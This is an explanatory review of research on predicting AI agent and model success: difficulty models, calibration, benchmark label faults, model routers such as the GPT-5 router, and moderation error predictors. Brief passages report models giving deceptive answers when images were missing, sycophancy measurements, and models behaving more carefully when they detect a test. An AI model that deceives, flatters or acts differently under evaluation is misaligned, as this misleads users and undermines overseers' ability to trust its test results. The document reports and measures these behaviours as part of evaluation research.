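Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and its scaffold adds 0.5. On a task of difficulty 1.5, the agent succeeds half the time. With a worse scaffold that subtracts 0.5, its success rate falls to 27%. On an easy task of difficulty −1.5, the same change lowers the success rate only from 95% to 88%.

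The sum assumes that a scaffold helps every model by the same amount on this scale. This assumption fit the available results well, but Ge and colleagues warn that it may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

The method also needs a difficulty for tasks that no agent has attempted. The researchers first fitted the formula to recorded results. They then held the resulting difficulties fixed and trained a linear model to estimate them from a description of each task. The description was either an embedding or 15 ratings by a language model, on matters such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how easily someone could verify the result.

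They used four coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro ask agents to resolve real issues in software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks at a command line, and GSO asks for faster versions of existing programs. Four kinds of test held back different parts of the results:

- Single results. The agent and the task both appeared elsewhere in the training data. The formula with separate numbers for model and scaffold did almost as well as one with a separate ability for every agent.
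- Tasks. The predictor knew the agents and other tasks from the same benchmark.
- Agents. The predictor knew the model and the scaffold, but not the combination.
- Whole benchmarks. The predictor knew the models, the scaffolds and three other benchmarks.

The table gives the AUROC for the last three. For new tasks and new benchmarks, the predictor uses the 15 ratings. The oracle is the same kind of formula fitted to all results, including the test results, so its AUROC is roughly the best the method could reach.

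| Held back | Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
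| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Predictions for new combinations of known models and scaffolds are nearly as accurate as the oracle's, so an operator who moves a known model to a known scaffold can expect them to remain about as accurate on tasks that other agents have already attempted. This doesn't apply to a newly released model, which has no ability estimate until somebody tests it.

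On an unseen benchmark, the predictor beats the baseline but remains far from the oracle. The baseline gives a hint about the cause. For new tasks, it is the agent's own success rate on the same benchmark, and for a new benchmark, it is the model's success rate on the other three. On SWE-bench Pro, the baseline drops from 0.656 to 0.571, a larger fall than the predictor's. Much of the loss may therefore come from knowing less about how good each agent is at the new kind of work, rather than from misjudging the tasks. (The two tests didn't include exactly the same agents, so the comparison is rough.)

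An operator can reduce that part of the loss by running the agent on some tasks. Ge and colleagues tried this with 30 combinations on SWE-bench Verified. Before an agent ran any tasks, their formula estimated its ability as accurately as about ten randomly chosen tasks would have. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate and the method of choosing tasks made little difference. They estimated that an average run of all 500 tasks costs $350 to $500, so 40 tasks would cost about $28 to $40. However, the difficulty of these tasks was already known, and a council would first have to estimate the difficulty of its own.

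Adding embeddings to the ratings slightly improved the predictions for new tasks on three of the four benchmarks, but worsened them on both unseen benchmarks. Fedorova and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they added topics to their reasoning groups.

The descriptions also contained information that a user reporting a bug doesn't have. Besides the problem statement and the state of the code, the language model was given the reference solution and the tests that decide whether a solution passes. With ratings based on the problem statement alone, AUROC for new tasks fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.774 to 0.710 on GSO. An operator would still have the code, so the loss in practice may be smaller.

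### A high AUROC without any knowledge of the task

When researchers pool the results of many agents, a predictor can score well just by distinguishing good agents from bad ones. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its tasks and another completes 30%, with equally many attempts each. A predictor that assigns 0.9 to every attempt by the first agent and 0.3 to every attempt by the second has an AUROC of 0.81. But it can't help an operator who uses only the better agent decide which tasks to withhold, because it gives all of that agent's attempts the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

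Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, measured the size of this effect. (A rollout is one full attempt at a task by an agent.) They collected results from 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, web browsing, office work and security, among other fields. A predictor that used each agent's ability but gave every task the same difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised AUROC to 0.806, although this still didn't distinguish harder from easier tasks within a benchmark. The fitted difficulties themselves reached only 0.937.

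Ge and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.840 for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but much of the margin over chance comes from the agents' average success rates. The baseline scored 0.718 using those rates, and the task ratings added the remaining 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues' AUROC of 0.747 for demand ratings, on single answers from unseen benchmarks, is not comparable with Ge and colleagues' 0.696 for agents on SWE-bench Pro, also unseen. Zhou and colleagues calculated theirs for one model at a time across several benchmarks, while Ge and colleagues calculated theirs across several agents on one benchmark.

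Krsteski and Meyer removed both advantages by comparing tasks only with others from the same benchmark. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if there is no relationship between them.

Their most useful single signal was a model's uncertainty about text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task with a description of its environment and wrote out up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about it. A small model then read the reasoning and, at each point, gave probabilities for the next token. The entropy of those probabilities,

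H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the possible tokens v,

is high when many continuations are plausible. The full predictor used entropy from five small models, the disagreement between them, embeddings and simple facts about the task description.

| Information used | Correlation, benchmark represented in training | Correlation, unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
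| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.225 is weak. In a related comparison of fitting methods, the method that transferred best correctly ordered 60% of task pairs from an unseen benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. Its correlation averaged 0.295 with a standard deviation of 0.23 across benchmarks, so it was probably close to zero on some of them. A random forest had the highest correlation when the training data included the benchmark (0.475) and the lowest when it didn't (0.130).

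These predictions can help benchmark designers who would otherwise have to run many agents on every draft task. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that their method uses 25 times fewer tokens than ten full runs per task. The saving is much smaller for an operator deciding whether to start a single run. They estimate that a prediction takes about 40,000 tokens and a run about 100,000, although small, cheap models do much of the reading for a prediction.

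They also predict how difficult a task is for agents in general, which can't show that one agent is bad at spreadsheets and another at web forms. A rank correlation doesn't show whether any probability is right.

### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

Running agents is expensive, so developers would like to predict how well an agent will perform from ordinary short-answer questions. Two studies seem to disagree about whether this works.

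*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of up to 12 models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with their scores on agent benchmarks. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. For example, six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that 100 well-chosen questions can predict a model's agent score. They started with about 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and results for 14 models. For each agent benchmark, they looked for questions on which the stronger agents did either better or worse than the weaker ones, and for questions that captured the main differences between the models. They then used a regression to convert a model's results on the 100 chosen questions into a predicted agent score.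 They held out each model in turn and repeated the whole selection without it.

| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with web and files) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (issues with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests for bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

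The two studies differ in which models they tested and which scores they used. Qin and colleagues took the ordinary benchmark scores from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the agent scores from the finished versions. Developers may add much of a model's skill as an agent during that later training, and a test of the base model can't detect it. Qin and colleagues also used each benchmark's total score. When most models score between 80 and 90, the total barely distinguishes them, but a few of the questions may still do so. Song and colleagues tested finished models and searched for those questions.

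When the search covers 60,000 questions and has only 13 models to learn from, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Testing on a held-out model guards against this, but the 14 models include closely related ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When one is held out, the other stays in the training data, so the test is easier than predicting a new generation of models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used in fitting, and they recommend refreshing the set regularly.

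The questions used to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified are another reason for caution. The benchmark involves only text, but 65 of the 100 questions test the understanding of images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply. They may therefore indicate a model's general strength without measuring anything an agent needs to fix software. If so, improving a model's handling of images would raise its predicted coding score without changing its actual score.

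Questions closer to an agent's work may be a safer basis for prediction. Qin and colleagues cut successful agent runs into pieces and asked base models for the next step, such as which command to type or which plan to follow. Scores on these questions had a much stronger positive correlation with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the coding questions came from a sister collection of the same benchmark, which could explain part of the correlation, but scores on questions based on web research also correlated strongly.

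Even a perfect version of either method would give only an average score for each model. That could help a buyer shortlist models, but an operator would still not know which requests to refuse.

### How well agents judge their own work

An agent that has finished a task has seen any error messages or missing pages and its own changes of plan, so its confidence might be informative. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each of 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and after each run asked them to rate the correctness of their work from 0 to 100. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from spring 2026.

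The next table summarises results for the models that stood out. "Sorting" means that accuracy rises when an operator keeps only the highest-confidence runs.

| Model | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Well calibrated, with strong sorting | Overconfident, with modest sorting |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Consistently underconfident | Overconfident, with modest sorting |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Strong sorting | Overconfident, with little or no sorting |
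| Most other models | Modest sorting | Overconfident, with little or no sorting |

An operator can't assume that a confidence score that is useful on one benchmark will be useful on another, even with the same model. Confidence ratings from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to pick out good answers to research questions, but not correctly handled airline bookings. Both the task and the scaffold differed between the two benchmarks.

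Newer models are generally better calibrated, but their discrimination has not improved as steadily. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally risen from a low level. On GAIA, it has stayed about the same, and has fallen for some of the latest models. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, describes the same pattern.

The τ-bench results are uncertain because the benchmark has few tasks. An agent that completes 80% of them fails on about five. Running each task five times gives more attempts but no new kinds of failure.

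A confidence estimate made after a run also comes too late to prevent a wrong refund, unless a person reviews the work before it takes effect. Forecasts made before the run come early enough, but those that Barkan and colleagues collected were overconfident.

Running each task five times also shows how much of an agent's success nobody could have predicted. If an agent has a chance p of completing a certain task, the lowest possible average Brier score on it is p(1 − p). Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). Any predictor that sees only the task therefore has a Brier score of at least

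(1 − consistency) / 4

For an agent that completes each task in four out of five runs, consistency is 0.36 and the lowest possible score is 0.16. With only five runs per task, this calculation underestimates the limit by about a fifth on average. All models showed only modest consistency, even though the researchers had removed deliberate randomness from the models that allow it. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations remain, and a slightly different first step can change the steps that follow.

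The limit applies only before the run. A monitor that watches the agent take a wrong turn can still raise the alarm.

Rewording a task can also lower an agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every task in five ways that imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because an agent that misreads an airline request still has only a few possible actions, whereas one that misreads a research question can start an entirely different search. A benchmark with one tidy wording per task would miss these losses, and a predictor fitted to it would overestimate how well agents do the same tasks in users' own words.

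### When the benchmark marks agents wrongly

For agents, many of the labels a success predictor learns from are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was higher on the cleaned set than on the full one, and calibration improved most noticeably. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

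A small rate of wrong labels can also hide a good predictor. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks, a predictor ranks its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.85, and the benchmark rejects one in ten correct solutions at random. The recorded success rate is then 81%. Of the 19% recorded as failures, almost half are really successes, and the predictor has no reason to rank those lower. The measured AUROC falls to

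(0.10 / 0.19) × 0.85 + (0.09 / 0.19) × 0.5 = 0.68.

For an agent that completes only 70% of its tasks, the same rate of wrong rejections lowers AUROC to 0.78. Faulty labels therefore distort AUROC more as agents improve, just as they do with acceptance thresholds. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the stronger agent had become less predictable.

Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used agent benchmarks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that agents often failed and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found signs of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen some tasks or their solutions during training.

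The two faults bias a predictor in opposite directions. If agents fail a task because its description omits something the tests require, a predictor trained on those results underestimates them on that kind of work. It may then reject a request from a user who has described a similar problem fully. If a model has memorized the solution to a published bug, the predictor overestimates the model's ability to fix such bugs and may wrongly approve an attempt at a new one.

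Krsteski and Meyer suggest using the predictions themselves to find faulty tasks. They subtract the predicted difficulty from the actual difficulty, both measured relative to other tasks in the benchmark. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be unsolvable as described, and one that turns out much easier may be contaminated. They give two examples from OpenAI's audit:

| Fault found by OpenAI | Actual difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Difference | Success rate |
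|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information in the description | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 | 9.0% |
| Contamination | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 | 71.8% |

Both differences have the expected sign, but the predictor gave the two tasks the same difficulty, so it did not help tell them apart. The success rates alone would have shown that one was unusually hard and the other fairly easy. With a predictor this weak, the method will mostly flag hard tasks as faulty and easy ones as contaminated, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

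Some labels can be accurate but misleading because they reduce a more complicated result to success or failure. GSO requires a program to reach at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version, so a program that reaches 94% counts as a failure, even though a user might be very happy with it. On Terminal-Bench, agents attempted each task several times, and Ge and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least half of the attempts worked. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each of five attempts would get the label "solved" 68% of the time. Treating every attempt as a separate result avoids this inflation, and Ge and colleagues reached the same broad conclusions when they repeated their test for new tasks that way.

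Before fitting a predictor, a developer can check the recorded failures by hand. For the agent that completes 90% of its tasks, this means reviewing 19% of the attempts and correcting nearly half of those labels. This review wouldn't reveal successes that came from memory. To find those, the developer has to test the agent on tasks written after its training ended.

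## Evidence from real users and deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers knew which attempts succeeded, but operators with live users rarely do. Their logs record what people asked and how the system replied, but usually not whether the reply was right or how another system would have replied.

The most direct test would be to fit a success predictor on benchmarks, record its predictions for live requests without refitting it, and have people check a random sample of the outcomes. No public study seems to have done this. The available evidence comes from a company's measurements of its own chatbot, software that chooses between models for real users, and labelled collections of online content and email.

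### How real requests differ from test questions

Benchmark questions usually include everything needed to answer them, but a user may ask what a parking sign means and forget to attach the photograph. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar test, which removed the images from a benchmark of questions about images. The older reasoning model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning model did so 9% of the time. A predictor fitted to o3's results on the original questions could not have learned to expect these failures, because all of those questions had images.

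Real requests also come in conversations. Suppose a resident asks about parking permits and then writes "And for my mother?" A predictor that reads only the second message can't tell what it is about. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial on the workplace chat service Slack in which sessions ran from one to twelve turns. OpenAI added a set of conversations with many turns to its test of disallowed content to make the test more like real use. It also made that set harder on purpose, so a lower score there doesn't show how much the realism matters.

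The choice of prompts can change how large an improvement looks. The system card compares GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 on three kinds of factual request:

| Prompts | Web access | What counted as an error | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | No | A wrong answer | 13% |
| Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | Yes | A false claim within the answer | 65% |
| Public benchmarks that ask for long answers | With and without | A false claim within the answer | More than 80% |

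Web access and scoring explain part of the spread, but a buyer who saw only the first or last row would have misjudged the improvement on realistic prompts. The labels for those prompts are also uncertain, because a language model with web access graded the answers and human assessors agreed with it on only 75% of the claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the humans did.

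Offline test results can be close to results in deployment. OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that resembled live traffic. The score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are averages, so they don't show whether anyone could predict which replies would be sycophantic.

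Live measurements also help with models that behave differently when they detect a test. If a model is more careful during tests, its benchmark results overstate its success in deployment, and a predictor fitted to them will be too optimistic. Reweighting the benchmark data can't correct this if the model detects that every benchmark question is a test, because the data then contain no examples of its ordinary behaviour.

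### How a router chooses a model

The main deployed use of success predictors is routing. A router receives a request and picks one of several models to answer it, usually to avoid paying for an expensive model when a cheap one will do. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, write the choice as picking the model m with the largest value of

r̂(x, m) − λ ĉ(x, m)

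where r̂ is the predicted quality of the model's answer to request x (its chance of success, if answers are simply right or wrong), ĉ is the predicted cost in dollars and λ sets how much quality a dollar is worth.

Suppose a cheap model has a predicted success rate of 0.80 and costs $0.001 per answer, while an expensive one has a predicted rate of 0.90 and costs $0.02. With λ = 4, the cheap model scores 0.796 and the expensive one 0.82, so the router picks the expensive one. Adding the same amount to both predictions wouldn't change the choice. If both predictions were halved, the scores would be 0.396 and 0.37, and the router would pick the cheap model.

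To train a router, researchers usually run every model on every training question. In live use, only the chosen model answers, so the operator doesn't learn how the others would have answered. Suppose the council's router sends only short permit questions to the cheap model, and 90% of its answers are right. The council still wouldn't know how well the cheap model handles long questions. If a new version of that model could answer them well, the router would keep sending them to the expensive model, so the council wouldn't find out.

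*OrcaRouter* (2026), a technical report, describes a commercial router that starts from a complete table of results on selected prompts, then updates its estimates from partial feedback in deployment. Its method, LinUCB, adds a bonus to the score of any model whose performance on similar requests is uncertain, so the router occasionally tries such models instead of relying on old results.

### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

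Torti and colleagues report in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) that most routers are still tied to the tasks and models in their training data. To examine why this causes problems, they held out one benchmark at a time from each of two collections of recorded results, RouterBench (34,771 prompts, 11 models) and SPROUT (43,887 prompts, 13 models).

One of the simplest routers the researchers tested looks up the 100 training prompts closest in meaning to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. When the training data included the new prompt's benchmark, more than 95% of those prompts came from that benchmark. When the researchers removed it, most of them came from a single other benchmark (78% on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT, on average). This other benchmark was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model to use.

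The next table gives the average value of the chosen models' answers on held-out benchmarks, after subtracting the cost. Higher is better.

| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model in the training data | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Weighted benchmark averages, by meaning | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Nearest neighbours by activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
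| Weighted benchmark averages, by activations | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

On unfamiliar tasks, looking up similar prompts by meaning was no better than ignoring the prompt. The weighted version did better because it draws on several benchmarks and gives more weight to those that the new prompt resembles. The methods in the last two rows compare prompts using a 7-billion-parameter language model's activations at the end of each prompt.

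Torti and colleagues found that activations much more often retrieve neighbours with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, although this doesn't explain the whole gain. Users seldom specify such a format, so the gain could be smaller in a chatbot. The experiment used recorded answers to benchmark questions, not live traffic.

Other routers have done much worse on new tasks. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two routers trained on results from every model averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on three unseen benchmarks, while always using the largest model gave 64.5%. On one of the three, both routers scored below the smallest model. A third router, trained only on feedback about the models it had chosen, averaged 66.1%, so training on partial feedback does not necessarily make a router worse.

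Feng and colleagues had a more encouraging result with routers trained on ordinary benchmark questions. The routers chose a model for each step in a team of agents, where the prompts are unusual because they include instructions to plan or to check another agent's work. Six of seven routers beat the largest model on average, and the best scored 76.5% to the model's 71.5%. The researchers scored only the team's final answer, so the experiment can't show which individual choices were right.

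### Routers judged by users

In the Slack trial, 15 people used a chatbot that showed them answers from two models in a pool of ten. They marked the better answer or declared a tie, producing 234 comparisons over 40 sessions. Feng and colleagues trained each router on 32 sessions and tested it on the other eight. A router succeeded if it chose the model whose answer the user had preferred.

They had earlier tested the same designs with a simulated user, a language model playing a given persona. The table shows some of the results.

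| Router | Score with simulated user | Score with real users |
|---|---|---|
| GMTRouter (uses the person's history) | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| PersonalizedRouter (uses the person's history) | 67.9% | 83.1% |
| EloRouter (uses only each model's overall rating) | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Always the largest model | 58.1% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid LLM (weighs a weak model against a strong one) | 57.9% | 73.7% |
| MLPRouter (a small neural network) | 52.9% | 78.8% |

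GMTRouter ranked first with the simulated user but sixth with real users. Across the 13 routers and simple rules in both tests, the rank correlation is 0.60, so the simulation was a useful but unreliable guide to the ranking with real users.

The sample is very small. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test set of 59 comparisons in which ties count as half a vote. One vote would then be worth 1.7 points, and GMTRouter would be about seven votes behind the winner. EloRouter picks the model with the higher overall rating regardless of the question, yet it finished only half a vote behind the winner. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence that predicting success for each request improved the choice of model.

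The researchers retrained the routers on votes from the Slack users, so the trial compares router designs. It also doesn't show what happens when a predictor moves from a benchmark to deployment, where a router that hadn't been retrained could have done worse.

*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes a public website that tests 19 routers at once. Each router recommends a model for the user's request, and the site shows answers from the two models with the most recommendations. The user picks the better answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. A router gets a result only if it recommended one of those two models.

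This leaves many choices without a label. If only one router picks the specialist model that a request needs, that router gets no credit, because the site never shows the specialist model's answer. By 8 June 2026 the site had recorded 261 matches but only 109 votes, so more than half of the matches had no outcome.

Lai and colleagues suggest, from results they call preliminary, that routers with strong offline designs don't do uniformly well with users. The two trials also ranked the routers differently. A router based on matrix factorisation, which learns a few hidden traits for each model and request, came first in the RouteJudge ranking but twelfth of 14 on Slack. The small neural network came third on Slack but won only 39% of its RouteJudge comparisons. The users, models and training data all differed between the trials, so another operator can't safely rely on either ranking.

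### What votes can't reveal

Some predictors learn directly from user votes. Feng and colleagues cite Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method that predicts preferences between models for each prompt. A standard formula for such predictions gives every model a strength θ that depends on the request x:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(θ_A(x) − θ_B(x))

If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, users should prefer A 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both strengths leaves this unchanged, so votes determine only the difference between the models, and both could be excellent or both could be useless. A predictor trained on such votes can help the council choose a model, but it can't estimate the probability that the chosen model will be right, so the council can't use it to set an acceptance threshold.

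A "both bad" button adds some of the missing information, because it separates two good answers from two poor ones. But users may still not be able to tell whether an answer is correct. A resident who asks which day the council collects paper doesn't know the answer, so they may prefer a clear, friendly reply that gives the wrong day.

### The GPT-5 router

The router with the largest known user base was part of ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice was based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

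OpenAI said that it trained the router continuously on signals from use, including "when users switch models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness". The performance of a router trained this way would not show how well a predictor fitted only to benchmarks works in deployment. OpenAI's description also gives no figure for how often the router chose a suitable model.

Each signal also misses some failures. Users switch models only if they notice a problem, and a preference between two answers can reflect style. Correctness would be the most useful signal, but OpenAI didn't explain how it judged answers or what share of requests it checked. The router's choices also determine which model's answers get feedback.

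Fortune (2025) reported complaints about the launch from users and developers, many of whom blamed the router. Some were angry about losing older models they had grown fond of, so the complaints don't measure routing errors.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to release notes of 11 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, reports that soon after the launch OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. According to an unnamed source, the long waits for answers then reduced the number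 of people who used ChatGPT each day. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

A router can thus choose the model most likely to be right and still fail by the measure its owner cares about. The removal doesn't show that the router predicted correctness badly, since no published figure measures how accurate its predictions were.

### Predicting errors in content moderation

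Success predictors suit content moderation because a platform can let a model handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for this purpose in *LLM Performance Predictors*. It uses the probabilities the model gave to its possible decisions, its stated confidence, and whether it called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The predictor runs after the model decides but before the decision takes effect.

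The paper describes its setting as a real-world workflow, but the data came from two fixed collections, one of 1,680 English texts and one of 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. Every input had a label, and a decision counted as correct if it matched that label. None of the inputs came from a live stream in which topics and policies change.

Bachar and colleagues also trained and tested the predictor separately on each collection, so the results don't show whether a predictor trained on texts would work on videos. Even without such a transfer, the predictor's performance varied. For GPT-4o mini, its AUROC was 0.93 on the texts and 0.89 on the videos. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.88 on the texts and 0.68 on the videos, where the model's probability for its own decision was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.75.

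The reported savings look too large. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the researchers put the cost at $127 if the platform trusts every decision and $38 if it uses the predictor, which sent 148 decisions to reviewers. The test set contained 135 errors, so each error cost about $0.94. The researchers set the cost of a review at 0.64 times that, or $0.60, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $89, more than the $38 reported for using the predictor.

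The cause seems to be their cost formula, which leaves out the cost of each error that a reviewer catches and then also subtracts that cost from the total. Counting every cost once gives about $127, so the reviews saved no money. The predictor could still save money on a platform where errors cost much more than reviews.

The predictor's flags could be less reliable in deployment if the error rate is lower there. The reported figures imply that the predictor flagged about 70% of GPT-4o mini's errors and 7% of its correct decisions. About 15% of decisions in the test set were wrong, and 64% of the flagged decisions were errors. If only 5% of live decisions were wrong and the predictor flagged errors and correct decisions at the same rates as in the test set, only about 35% of flagged decisions would be errors, and reviewers would spend most of their time confirming correct decisions.

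### An analogy from phishing filters

A phishing filter is only an analogy, because it classifies emails rather than predicting whether an AI system will succeed. But organisations also set the filter's threshold on older data, to keep false alarms within a limit.

In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on three older public email collections, aiming for each filter to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. They then applied those thresholds to DataPhish 2025, a recent collection. The table shows the share of legitimate emails each filter flagged.

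| Legitimate mail used to set the threshold | Word-frequency filter | Embedding filter | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin (2002) | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| CEAS (2008) | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam (an academic mailing list) | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

At the rates in the first row, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms from either trained filter, when the limit allowed 100. Even when the researchers set the threshold above the score of every legitimate SpamAssassin email in the calibration set, the best trained filter flagged 8.9% of the new legitimate emails.

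The filters could still rank the new emails by how likely they were to be phishing. One that compared each email with both known phishing and known legitimate mail had an AUROC of 0.989, but it flagged 22.5% of legitimate emails at the old threshold. In theory, success predictors can also keep ranking well while their calibration fails.

Hakim and colleagues traced the problem to changes in legitimate mail. The trained filters had learned what ordinary email looked like in the older collections, and they scored newer messages as more suspicious. The researchers' own filter, CyberCane, scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. It flagged far fewer legitimate emails than the trained filters but also caught less phishing (86% against 98% or more, with thresholds set on SpamAssassin). When the researchers set thresholds on mail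 from the same source as the test mail, the trained filters stayed close to the limit.

DataPhish contains 3,075 original emails, each with three versions rewritten by language models, and isn't any organisation's live mail. The rewrites inflated the results of an earlier test of the retrieval method behind CyberCane, because the data was split randomly and 96% of the test emails had another version in the training data. The method caught 99.1% of phishing emails overall, but only 82.1% of those with no other version in the training data. An operator who tests a success predictor on logged requests could make the same mistake, because users often resend a failed request in slightly different words.

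## Does the system chosen for predictability stay the more predictable one?

A buyer who compares two AI systems can tolerate both becoming less predictable in deployment. The choice was right as long as the system that was more predictable on the benchmark is still more predictable there, even if it has to refuse more questions than planned. A buyer who gave up accuracy for predictability also needs the remaining lead in predictability to be large enough to justify the lost accuracy.

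Most experiments measure how much worse a success predictor performs on new material. This doesn't show whether the more predictable system stays that way, because two systems can both become harder to predict and keep their ranking, or swap ranks while their average predictability hardly changes.

### A worked reversal

Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are type 1 and half are type 2. Each system has a success predictor that classifies each question by type and outputs the system's exact success rate on that type.

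| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on type 1 | 95% | 85% |
| Success on type 2 | 15% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 75% |
| Brier score | 0.0875 | 0.1775 |

If a system succeeds on a share p of some inputs and its predictor gives them all the probability a, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − a)²

The second term is zero here because the predictions are exactly right. System A has the better (lower) Brier score because its success rates are close to 0 and 1, which leaves little uncertainty. A buyer who puts predictability before accuracy therefore chooses A.

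In use, half the inputs belong to a new type 3, which both predictors mistake for type 1. Types 1 and 2 make up a quarter each. System A succeeds on 60% of type 3 and System B on 85%. A's predictor still says 0.95, so its expected squared error on type 3 is 0.24 + 0.1225 = 0.3625. B's predictor says 0.85, which happens to be right, so its error is only 0.1275. The new Brier scores are

A: 0.25 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.1275 + 0.5 × 0.3625 = 0.225

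B: 0.25 × 0.1275 + 0.25 × 0.2275 + 0.5 × 0.1275 = 0.1525

The buyer now has the less predictable and less accurate system, since A's accuracy is 57.5% and B's is 80%. With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, each system would have accepted half the benchmark questions, and 5% of A's accepted answers and 15% of B's would have been wrong. In deployment, each would accept three-quarters of the inputs, which A's buyer may take for an improvement. But the error rate among accepted answers would rise to 28% for A and stay at 15% for B.

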